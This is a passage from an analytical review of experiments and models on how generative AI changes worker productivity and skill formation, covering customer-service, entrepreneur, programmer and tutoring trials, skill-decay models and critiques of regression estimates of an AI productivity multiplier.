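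*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, properly randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of 5,940 new agents had an assistant that diagnosed a customer's problem and proposed a solution. On average, access to it cut the time to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

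The table divides agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the trial. The third column gives the estimated effect of using the assistant in every chat rather than never using it.

| Earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem, effect of access | Time to identify the problem, effect of full use | Customer rating (1 to 5), effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −15.5% | +0.81 |
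| Second fifth | −10.4% | −30.4% | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | −37.0% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | −31.5% | not significant |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | −16.7% | −0.28 |

Access to the assistant saved more time for the lowest fifth by skill than for the highest, mainly because the lowest fifth used it in 39% of chats and the highest in 18%. With full use, the estimated savings are almost the same for both groups and about twice as large for those in the middle, so φ neither rises nor falls steadily with skill for this part of the job. For whole chats, φ falls with skill, since access shortened them by 5.7% in the lowest fifth and made no significant difference in the highest.

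The estimated differences in customer ratings are much larger but hard to believe. The estimates for full use imply that the lowest fifth's average rating would rise from 2.2 to 4.3 out of 5, while the highest fifth's would fall from 4.0 to 2.5. An assistant that mostly helps at the start of a chat seems unlikely to reverse the ranking of the best and worst agents.

Regression to the mean is a likely reason. Some agents with very low ratings in one month were unlucky, so their ratings would tend to recover the next month even without AI. Comparing them with equally low-rated agents in the control group should remove this effect. But the estimated effect of access in the lowest fifth, 0.81 points, is about the same as the entire rise among agents who had the assistant, 0.80 points. This implies that low-rated agents without it did not recover at all. The two figures could be this close if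 the calculation adjusted for one time trend across all agents instead of a separate trend for each fifth.

Ni and colleagues offer other evidence that AI made the best agents worse. When agents in the highest fifth used the assistant, they replied 9% more slowly and more of their customers returned within ten minutes. They also seemed to spend more time on the other chats they were handling at the same time, although that estimate is less certain. These measures did not determine which fifth an agent belonged to, so regression to the mean should affect them less. The harm to the best agents may therefore be real but smaller than the ratings suggest.

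The groups in this trial differed only in access to the assistant. Alibaba's rules about what agents could offer customers stayed the same, which may explain why the assistant sped up chats without solving more problems. A trial that also gave agents more authority might have had a different result.

### Entrepreneurs and programmers

In Kenya, the stronger participants gained more. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to receive either a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Over five months, the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But performance improved by about 15% among owners whose businesses had been doing well and fell by about 8% among those whose businesses had been doing badly. A single multiplier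 fitted to everyone would be close to 1, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

Both groups asked the AI similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the different results to which suggestions owners chose and how they carried them out. The experiment randomised only the source of advice, and owners were free to run their businesses as they wished.

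Studies of programmers differ on whether more or less experienced developers gain more from AI. In three randomised trials with almost 5,000 developers, Cui and colleagues found that a coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for the less experienced. In a trial at Google, AI cut the time spent on tasks by 21%, and experienced developers gained more. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) also found gains mainly among experienced developers, in observational data on more than 160,000 people. Occupation alone therefore does not determine whether φ rises or falls with skill.

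Two trials by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, show how unstable φ can be even among experts. In early 2025, 16 developers submitted 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers had worked on the software projects for five years on average and mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude models, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

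METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves. The table converts the change in task time into φ, treating a finished task as one unit of output.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
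| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, including one who avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. These omissions probably make the measured gain too small. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who took part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

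METR's trials do not test whether novices gain more than experts, because almost all the participants were experienced. They are mainly useful here as a reason not to treat φ as a fixed property of expert programmers. Evidence from outside experiments is no more consistent. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites estimates for AI coding tools that range from no effect to 40% more accepted code changes, and some early gains faded after a few months.

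### Missing knowledge and the ability to check

AI may help in two ways that favour different people, which would explain much of the disagreement. It can supply knowledge that a worker lacks, which helps weaker workers most. It can also produce suggestions that someone has to choose from and check, which favours people who already know the work.

As an example of missing knowledge, suppose two support agents, a novice and an expert, each handle four problems an hour. The novice knows the answer to 50% of them and the expert to 90%. AI supplies the right answer to half of the problems an agent could not otherwise solve, and agents can tell when it is right.

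| | Solved per hour without AI | Solved per hour with AI | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| Expert | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.06 |

The AI is equally good for both agents, but the expert has few gaps for it to fill. In general, if an agent knows a share k of the answers and AI supplies a share a of the rest, then

φ = 1 + a(1 − k)/k

which falls as k rises. This fits the software company, where the assistant had learned from past conversations and so could pass on what the best agents already knew. Its gains were also largest on moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the data for the AI to learn from.

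AI scribes, which draft notes of medical appointments, save the most time for doctors who were slow at paperwork, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

To illustrate choosing and checking, suppose two shop owners receive the same ten suggestions from an AI. Each good suggestion raises profit by 4% and each bad one lowers it by 5%. A skilled owner follows 80% of the good suggestions and 20% of the bad ones. An unskilled owner cannot tell them apart and follows all ten. The table adds up the expected effects on profit.

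| Good suggestions out of ten | Skilled owner | Unskilled owner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +11% | −5% |
| 7 | +19% | +13% |
| 9 | +28% | +31% |

With five good suggestions, φ is 1.11 for the skilled owner and 0.95 for the unskilled one, a pattern like the one in Kenya. With nine, the unskilled owner gains more, because the skilled owner still rejects a fifth of the good advice. The two owners gain equally when about 83% of the suggestions are good. So better AI can make φ fall with skill instead of rising with it, even if the people and the business stay the same. The Kenyan adviser ran on GPT-4, and a more reliable model might not hurt the weaker owners.

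Most tasks involve some of both. In the Argentine experiment, supplying knowledge seems to have mattered more, since the gap shrank by three quarters, but the more educated group wrote better prompts and so kept some of its advantage. Highly skilled people can also fail to catch AI's mistakes, as the consultants did when they used it for a task it could not do.

The skill needed to check an AI's answers may also differ from skill at the job. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. The model improved average performance on later tasks. Skill at drawing out, filtering and verifying the model's answers best predicted who gained most, while grades and prior knowledge did not predict it. This skill resembles Shin and Kang's convergence capacity, but Anand could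 not assign it at random, so its link to larger gains might partly reflect something else, such as effort.

If that is right, grouping workers by past performance can hide large differences in φ. Novices and experts might have the same average gain even though gains vary widely within each group.

### Trials that also change how people work

The Kenyan shop owners and the American support agents differed in country, task, AI model and measure of success, as well as in how they organised their work, so comparing these studies alone does not show that the organisation of work matters. To isolate its effect, a trial has to vary how work is organised while keeping the AI tool the same.

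The startup experiment in *Mapping AI into Production* comes closest. Firms with the case studies earned more revenue, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and wanted 39.5% less outside capital. The revenue gains were concentrated at the top, but that finding compares the highest revenues in one group with the highest revenues in the other. It does not show that the best firms gained most, because the firms that ended up at the top may have started anywhere.

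*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a 2024 trial in which researchers asked 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team of two, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Each team had one person from research and one from the commercial side. The table gives the quality of the ideas in standard deviations (SD), relative to people working alone without AI.

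| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.000 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Team of two | 0.245 | 0.392 | 0.147 |

AI added less than half as much to a team's work as to one person's. One explanation is that it supplied knowledge a teammate would otherwise have provided. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups proposed more balanced ideas when they used it. A person with AI did about as well as a team without it, using half as much labour.

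Espinal Maya's φ(D, W) could represent this kind of result, but φ(D) could not. The evidence is weak, however. The two gains differ by 0.226 SD, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts the standard error of that difference at about 0.16, so it could easily have arisen by chance. People with AI also received an hour of training in how to use it, so the gains combine the effects of the tool and the training.

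In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Teams with an AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, while teams of two people produced better images. A firm that replaced a human partner with AI could therefore gain or lose, depending on whether it needed text or images.

Other trials introduce a new tool and a new way of working at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated. In August 2024, Alibaba gave 302 of 647 customer-service workers an AI agent that handled standard chats by itself. The workers supervised it, took over when it failed, and handled all other chats themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that chats became shorter on average, but customers gave lower ratings to the kind of chat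 that the AI could handle. Workers paid more attention to their remaining chats, and service quality across all chats did not change materially.

The trial also suggests that the timing of human help matters. Quality held up when workers took over because of a technical problem, but not when they took over after a customer had become frustrated. Wang and colleagues conclude that workers should step in early. But the experiment did not randomise the timing, and frustrated customers might have given low ratings whatever the worker did.

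Breast-cancer screening shows how much a combined change can affect the apparent multiplier. Imas summarises a trial in which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, readings fell from 109,692 to 61,248 and cancers detected rose from 262 to 338, so detections per reading rose by a factor of 2.3.

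That figure overstates what AI did for each radiologist, because most scans went from two readers to one. If one radiologist working alone would find 90% of the cancers that two would find, removing the second reader would raise detections per reading by 80% without AI. AI still made the change worthwhile, because it let the hospitals save work and find more cancers instead of fewer. But using 2.3 as φ would credit AI with a gain that came partly from the new staffing rule.

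Instructions may affect how evenly people gain. Anand also tested giving participants conceptual maps, which lay out a subject's main ideas and how they relate, and found that the maps reduced the variation in results. Anand recommends that firms combine access to AI with brief training and simple standard procedures. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because a map of a subject is not a procedure for checking an AI's work.

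*Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a Harvard Business School trial registered for February 2026, examines who should design the AI. It is meant to compare agents built with local knowledge, a centrally built agent and Microsoft's standard Copilot at one large company. The comparison can show whether local design improves quality or productivity, but not how much of any gain came from better software and how much from involving the people who know the work.

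## When using AI changes workers' skills

Most experiments on AI at work last from a few minutes to a few months and treat people's skills as fixed. But people build skill by doing the work, so a tool that does part of it may change what they can do next year. Economists model skill as a stock that grows with practice and decays without it. The multiplier φ is then endogenous even if the tool stays the same, because the gain from AI depends on skill, and skill depends on past use of AI.

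### Output that rises first and falls later

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, let H be a worker's skill, which equals output without AI, and u the share of the job that AI does. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = κ(1 − u)(Hmax − H) − κuH

The first term represents learning, which moves skill towards the worker's potential, Hmax, and the second represents forgetting. Giving AI a larger share of the job, u, slows learning and speeds up forgetting, and κ sets the pace of both. Skill settles at (1 − u)·Hmax, so a worker who gives half the job to AI ends up with half their potential skill.

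Output is

Y = (1 − u)H + (α + βH − γu)u

Here α is AI's contribution regardless of who uses it, β is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill, and γ reflects that workers delegate the easiest tasks first. When β = 1, AI adds the same amount for everyone. If Hmax, α and γ are also 1, output is H + u − u².

With κ = 0.3 a year, a worker who discounts the future at 10% a year does best with u = 12.5%. A manager who expects to leave in about three years, and so discounts at 33%, would choose u = 26%. The table tracks a fully skilled worker who produced 100 before adopting AI.

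| Years with AI | Skill, worker's choice | Output, worker's choice | Skill, manager's choice | Output, manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 111 | 100 | 119 |
| 1 | 97 | 108 | 93 | 113 |
| 3 | 93 | 104 | 84 | 104 |
| 5 | 90 | 101 | 80 | 99 |
| 10 | 88 | 99 | 75 | 94 |
| Long run | 88 | 98 | 74 | 93 |

Adopting AI can be sensible even if it eventually lowers output. Under the worker's choice, the early gains exceed the later losses by 16% of a year's output in present value. Under the manager's choice, a worker whose pay follows output loses 3% of a year's output compared with never having had AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. It can also arise when the firm ignores the value of skill to the worker elsewhere, such as in finding another job.

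The multiplier does not reveal the trap. Under the manager's choice, the worker at first produces 1.19 times as much with AI as without it. This ratio rises to 1.26 in the long run, but only because the worker has become less productive without AI.

The model assumes that workers learn nothing from work done with AI or in the time it saves them, and that the tool does not change. If α were above 1.25 in this example, the worker's own choice would keep output above 100 permanently, so a decline in skill does not always mean a decline in output.

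### A gap that narrows and then widens

When β is above 1, skilled workers gain more from AI and use it more. This lowers their skill, so they use AI less and their skill recovers. As a result, workers with the same potential end up at the same skill level. When β is below 1, less skilled workers use AI more, which lowers their skill and makes them use it even more.

Caosun and Aral illustrate the second case with β = 0.3, Hmax = 5, α = 2.5 and γ = 1. The table uses these values for two workers who choose whatever maximises today's output.

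| | Less skilled worker | More skilled worker |
|---|---|---|
| Initial skill, and output without AI | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Share of work first given to AI | 90% | 55% |
| Output just after adoption | 1.81 | 2.30 |
| Output in the long run | 1.50 | 5.00 |

In a short experiment, AI would halve the gap between a less skilled and a more skilled worker. But the less skilled worker eventually loses all skill and produces only what AI can do alone, while the more skilled worker stops using AI and reaches full potential. The first outcome occurs when a worker's initial skill is below 1.67, and the second when it is above.

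Caosun and Aral report the same dividing line for a decision-maker with a 10% discount rate, but that line is correct only for a decision-maker who ignores the future. At 10%, even a worker with no skill would do better to practise. Working by hand would produce nothing at first, but its output over time would have a present value of 25 units, compared with 15 from leaving everything to AI. Leaving everything to AI is worth more only at discount rates above 23%. A permanent split in this example therefore depends on short-sighted decisions as well as on the tool.

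### More help, less effort

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) adds effort to the model. Output depends on the sum of skill, effort and AI help, so each can replace the others. Workers choose the effort that suits them now and ignore its effect on their future skill.

Suppose output is twice the square root of this sum, and a unit of effort is as bad for the worker as losing one unit of output. Workers then add effort until the sum reaches 1, so a little AI help replaces effort and leaves output unchanged. Suppose also that skill is either 0 or 4. Low-skilled workers move up at a rate of 0.1 plus their effort, and high-skilled workers who lose their skill move down at a rate of 1.

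| AI help | Effort of the low-skilled | Share who are high-skilled | Output of the low-skilled | Output of the high-skilled | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 38% | 2.00 | 4.24 | 2.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 2.00 | 4.47 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 9% | 3.46 | 5.29 | 3.63 |

As AI help rises from 0 to 1, output per worker doesn't fall in either skill group, but average output across all workers falls by 27% because fewer people become highly skilled. Once effort has reached zero, further help can only raise output. Aouad and colleagues prove that AI lowers average output in this way when skills fade quickly enough and learning is proportionally more sensitive to effort than output is to AI. If people moved between skill levels at fixed rates regardless of effort, more AI would never lower average output.

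Unreliable AI can reduce output even if skill never changes. Suppose a correct report is worth 100, and writing it by hand takes 40 worth of effort from a worker with no relevant skill. AI works 80% of the time, and the worker must choose how much to do before knowing whether it has worked.

| Share of the report AI can do when it works | Share the worker does | Average output | Output minus cost of effort |
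|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 60 |
| Half | 50% | 90 | 70 |
| All | 0% | 80 | 80 |

In this example, a more capable AI lowers output because the worker no longer makes up for the AI's failures. A more reliable AI can also lower output. If the AI worked only half the time, the worker would still write the whole report and output would stay at 100.

Aouad and colleagues call this a productivity paradox, but the last column shows that the effort saved is worth more than the output lost. The loss matters most when somebody else bears it, such as a client who relies on the report. The loss also requires that returns to extra input diminish faster and faster, as when a report is either finished or not. With a logarithmic or square-root function, more capable AI always raises output.

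Workers who can check the AI's answer before deciding whether to redo the work may divide into those who still practise and those who never do. In the same example, redoing the report is worthwhile only if the AI's version has less than a 60% chance of being right. A worker whose judgement of AI answers is correct 70% of the time should accept even the answers they doubt, because 63% of those are right. At 80% accuracy, only half of the doubted answers are right, so the worker redoes them and practises on about a third of all reports. Workers whose accuracy is below about 73% never practise.

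If skilled people are better at checking AI's output, workers can split into two clusters, with skilled people who keep practising in one and unskilled people who rely on AI in the other. Aouad and colleagues prove that two clusters are possible for some rates of skill decay and sets of skill levels, but not that they are likely. If everybody is equally good at checking, there is only one cluster.

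### The automation trap

Espinal Maya applies a similar argument to firms, using the model in which φ depends on workplace design, W. Good design is unprofitable for a firm whose staff have little augmentable skill. Without it, the staff get little feedback or varied work, so they gain skill slowly and lose it quickly, and good design remains unprofitable. Espinal Maya calls this the automation trap. In a firm that starts with skilled staff, good design and skill reinforce each other.

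The two equations are

dW/dt = speed × [W\*(H^A) − W]

dH^A/dt = β(W)·I − δ(W)·H^A

Better design raises β, the rate at which people form skill, and lowers δ, the rate at which they lose it. In a steady state, design equals W\*, the most profitable design for the current workforce, and skill equals β(W\*)·I/δ(W\*), where I is investment in education.

To find the steady states, Espinal Maya subtracts current skill from this last expression and looks for where the difference is zero. The difference starts above zero, falls, rises as better design becomes profitable, and falls again. Espinal Maya concludes that this shape guarantees three zeros: a stable low-skill state, a stable high-skill state and an unstable one between them.

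It does not, because the curve may rise without getting back to zero. Suppose next period's skill is

0.2 + b·H⁴/(1 + H⁴)

With b = 2, the steady states are near 0.20, 0.82 and 2.10. With b = 1, the difference between next period's skill and current skill has the same shape, but it falls to −0.31 at H = 0.77, rises only to −0.30 at H = 1 and then keeps falling, so the only steady state is near 0.20. This function has three steady states only if b is between about 1.5 and 13. The high-skill state disappears below that range, and the low-skill state disappears above it.

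The difference matters for policy. Espinal Maya recommends a temporary "big push" through education, subsidies or minimum design standards to get firms out of the trap. The table shows what happens after a push ends.

| Period | b = 2, start at 0.7 | b = 2, start at 0.9 | b = 1, start at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 1.53 | 0.52 |
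| 5 | 0.20 | 2.05 | 0.21 |

A temporary push that raises skill above 0.82 is enough to keep it high when b = 2, but only permanent support can do so when b = 1. Proving that the trap exists would require showing that, at some higher level of skill, the best design would make skill grow further.

The model also assumes that firms choose the best design for today's staff without considering how that design will change the staff's skills. A firm that looked ahead might escape the worse state without help. Espinal Maya predicts that firms' design scores will fall into two clusters, but nobody has collected those scores. The paper's data on 6,799 Colombian firms are a single snapshot from 2019–2020, before generative AI was in wide use, so they cannot show firms moving towards either state.

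### What people can do without the AI

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which experts lose skills they no longer practise, from "never-skilling", in which beginners do not acquire them. The best experiments are about learning something new.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations) and was not significantly faster on the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them.

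Shen and Tamkin then used screen recordings to group participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Questions at first, then AI wrote the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| AI repeatedly fixed or checked the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| AI wrote code, then answered questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
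| AI wrote code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people who used AI to understand the library averaged 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 who left the work or the debugging to it averaged 33%. But the groups are small and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious may simply have asked more questions. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so the study is about learning a new tool rather than a profession.

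A trial in Turkey provides better evidence on how the kind of AI help matters, because it varied that help at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of GPT-4 with ordinary textbooks and notes. GPT Base worked like a standard chatbot, while GPT Tutor used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports the results relative to students without AI.

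| | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | no difference |

Students with GPT Tutor avoided the harm but did not learn more than those without AI, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. Performance with AI is therefore a poor guide to learning. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its hints and its teacher input, so the trial does not show which prevented the harm.

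Evidence on experts losing skill is weaker. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that other changes in the centres or their patients caused the drop.

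The drop of about a fifth is also surprisingly quick. In Caosun and Aral's equation with κ = 0.3, a fully skilled worker who left everything to AI would lose only 7% of their skill in three months. The comparison is rough because detection rates do not translate directly into skill. Still, the drop may have been quick because doctors became less attentive when the AI was off, rather than because they forgot what they knew. If so, practice without AI might restore their performance quickly.

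Caosun and Aral also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose judgement gradually worsened after initial productivity gains. None of this shows how AI is affecting skill across the workforce. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that records of AI use show what people produce with it but not what they could do alone. Fan proposes linking those records, with users' consent, to independent tests and randomising whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

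### The case that AI speeds learning

AI can also give learners more feedback and better examples. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs of this among customer-support agents. When the AI assistant was down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced. Their speed during these outages is better evidence of learning than the speed of new agents while they had the assistant.

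Some tutoring trials also found gains. In a trial in Ghana, cited by Aouad and colleagues, pupils with an AI mathematics tutor improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than others over eight months. The tutoring added an hour of mathematics a week to normal lessons, which may explain part of the gain. In an American university trial, physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class.

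Evidence from older technology is somewhat reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students using a calculator still have to decide which calculation to do, whereas a chatbot can solve the whole problem for them.

Caosun and Aral's equation helps separate the effect of faster learning from that of less practice. Suppose AI feedback raises κ from 0.3 to 0.5. The table shows a beginner's skill as a percentage of potential.

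| | After 2 years | After 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 78% | 100% |
| AI gives feedback, worker does everything | 63% | 92% | 100% |
| AI does half the work, no feedback | 23% | 39% | 50% |
| AI does half the work and gives feedback | 32% | 46% | 50% |

Feedback speeds up learning but does not change the long-run level of skill, which depends only on how much work the person still does. The model understates that level if people also learn from work they do jointly with AI. If half of that joint work counted as practice, the long-run level in the last row would be 75%.

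### When AI does the junior work

Trainees often learn by doing simple work that pays for part of their training. If AI does that work more cheaply, firms have less reason to hire trainees, even if they will need experts later. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts are good at directing AI partly because they went through training that AI now lets others skip.

Suppose a firm has 100 senior staff, a tenth of whom leave each year, and 50 trainees who each take five years to qualify. AI lets it hire five trainees a year instead of ten. After paying for the AI, the firm saves $40,000 a year for each trainee position it cuts, but it later loses $40,000 a year in profit for each missing senior.

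| Year | Trainees | Senior staff | Change in annual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 100 | +$0.2 million |
| 5 | 25 | 100 | +$1.0 million |
| 10 | 25 | 80 | +$0.2 million |
| 20 | 25 | 60 | −$0.6 million |
| Long run | 25 | 50 | −$1.0 million |

The policy looks profitable for 11 years. It is worth $1.4 million to a manager who discounts at 33%, but it loses $3.8 million for an owner who discounts at 5%.

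*The Capability Transfer* (2026) makes this argument with a model of successive cohorts of workers. Managers see the wage savings, while the organisation later pays an "adaptability tax" because it lacks expertise. In every version of the model without apprenticeship, the savings are worth more than ten times the measurable tax at the manager's discount rate. The wage bill falls whether or not the firm is still training enough successors, so the firm would have to track its staff's skill directly to detect the problem.

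Keeping all ten trainees in the example would cost $1 million a year in forgone savings but avoid a loss that eventually reaches $2 million a year. It would avoid that loss only if the trainees still practised. If AI did half their work and they learned nothing from that half, they would qualify with less than half their potential skill.

A single firm might avoid the loss by hiring experts trained elsewhere, but this fails if every firm cuts training. The shortage of experts also matters less if AI can do the senior work by the time the shortage appears. AI is improving fast enough that this could happen within the decade or so before the firm's losses begin. But the firm has to decide how many trainees to hire long before it can know whether AI will be able to do that work.

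## What goes wrong in estimates and forecasts that fix the multiplier

Economists usually estimate φ(D) by comparing firms, sectors or countries that use different amounts of AI. If the better-organised ones also buy more AI, the estimated effect of AI includes part of the effect of good organisation.

The error can be large. Suppose a poorly organised firm has one unit of AI per worker and gains 5% in productivity, while a well-organised firm has two units and gains 40%. AI then adds 5 percentage points per unit in the first firm and 20 in the second. A regression of the gain on AI per worker (D) alone gives a slope of 35 points per unit, which is more than AI adds in either firm. It also implies that a firm with no AI would lose 30%.

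If W is 0 for poor organisation and 1 for good organisation, both firms fit the formula

gain = 5D + 15·D·W

The regression leaves out D·W, which is 0 in the poorly organised firm and 2 in the well-organised one. This causes omitted-variable bias, which equals the effect of the missing variable (15) times the amount that variable rises when D rises by one unit (here 2). The estimate is therefore 5 + 15 × 2 = 35.

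The bias can go in either direction, depending on who buys more AI.

| Who has two units of AI | Gain at D = 1 | Gain at D = 2 | Estimated effect per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The well-organised firm | 5% | 40% | +35 points |
| The poorly organised firm | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| Half the firms of each kind, at random | 12.5% | 25% | +12.5 points |

In the second row, AI appears harmful although both firms gain from it. Random assignment removes the bias, but the average effect of 12.5 points is still wrong for every firm in the sample. A well-organised firm that relied on it would buy too little AI, and a poorly organised one would buy too much. To fix this, the regression has to include the product D·W. Adding W only as a separate control lets well-organised firms start from a higher level, but does not let the effect of AI vary with W.

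### Colombian wages

A study of Colombian wages tests the three-skill model by estimating whether augmentable skill earns more where firms use more AI. The regression includes 71,167 workers and controls for education, experience and the routine content of their jobs. The relevant coefficient is on augmentable skill multiplied by D.

The data do not record who uses AI, so D is a composite of formality, education, income and firm size. Income is almost the same as wages, which are the outcome in the regression. A one-standard-deviation rise in D is associated with wages about 48% higher, but this gap could easily exist without any AI, because workers in high-income sectors are well paid by definition.

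The published coefficients also disagree with each other.

| Group | Coefficient in the results table | Coefficient in the text |
|---|---|---|
| All workers, with controls | +0.014 | +0.147 |
| Formal workers | +0.051 | +0.164 |
| Informal workers | −0.044 | −0.042 |

If the coefficient is 0.147, an extra standard deviation of augmentable skill raises pay by about 15 percentage points more where D is one standard deviation above average than where D is average. If it is 0.014, the difference is about one point. The larger figures come from a revised match between occupations and task descriptions, and the table seems to predate that revision.

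When the regression compares workers only within the same sector, the table's coefficient for all workers changes from +0.014 to −0.014, so the premium seems to come mostly from differences between sectors. In health alone the coefficient is 0.608, but this may partly reflect occupation, since hospitals pay doctors more than porters whether or not they use AI. In manufacturing it is −0.051 and could easily be zero.

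The study offers two defences. First, if the premium arose only because more able workers had better jobs, it would also appear among informal workers, but there it is negative. However, formal employers may reward qualifications more consistently, and formality is part of D. Second, the study uses each sector's capital intensity in 2018 and 2019 as an instrument, which gives a coefficient of 0.234. This would isolate the effect of AI only if capital had no other influence on the relative pay of skilled workers, and capital-skill complementarity is a good reason to think it has one. The estimates are consistent with an augmentation premium, but also with ordinary differences in who works where.

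### Colombian factories

The manufacturing survey, which Espinal Maya uses to test whether technology does more for well-managed firms, comes closer to measuring W. The survey covers 6,799 firms, but the regression uses averages for 44 sectors. The outcome is the share of firms that innovated, which is not a direct measure of productivity.

Spending on science, technology and innovation stands in for D. An index of management practices, from 0 to 1, stands in for W. It covers performance indicators, production targets, bonuses and promotion on merit. The estimated effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of spending is

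−0.1517 + 0.3038 × (management index)

The table shows what this implies for a sector that doubles its spending.

| Sector | Management index | Change in share of firms that innovate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst-managed quarter | 0.37 | −2.7 points |
| Average of all sectors | 0.50 | +0.1 points |
| Average of the best-managed quarter | 0.63 | +2.8 points |

The 0.3038 means that the effect of technology changes sign depending on the level of management, and that at the average level extra spending makes almost no difference. Espinal Maya misreads it as a 30% larger effect in well-managed sectors. The result is interesting because a model with one fixed multiplier can't capture it, but the evidence is weak. Firms that innovate report innovation spending almost by definition, so D and the outcome overlap. In the smaller sample of 18 service sectors, the interaction is 0.132 with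 a standard error of 0.213, so it could be zero.

The management index is a weak measure of the W in the theory. A factory can have many targets and bonuses and still have a supervisor review every AI recommendation. The survey also predates the spread of generative AI.

### Twenty countries

Shin and Kang's multiplier depends on AI use and on workers' convergence capacity, C. In data on 20 rich countries, AI adoption explains 31% of the variation in TFP growth. They report that adding the interaction between AI and C raises this to 86%. Refitting their published figures one step at a time shows where the increase comes from.

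| Variables in the regression | Variation in TFP growth explained |
|---|---|
| AI adoption | 31% |
| C | 78% |
| AI adoption and C | 83% |
| AI adoption, C and their interaction | 86% |

C accounts for nearly all of the result, and the interaction, which the theory is about, adds three points. The 95% interval for the interaction's coefficient runs from −0.001 to 0.057, so the data are compatible with AI adding the same amount to growth at every level of C.

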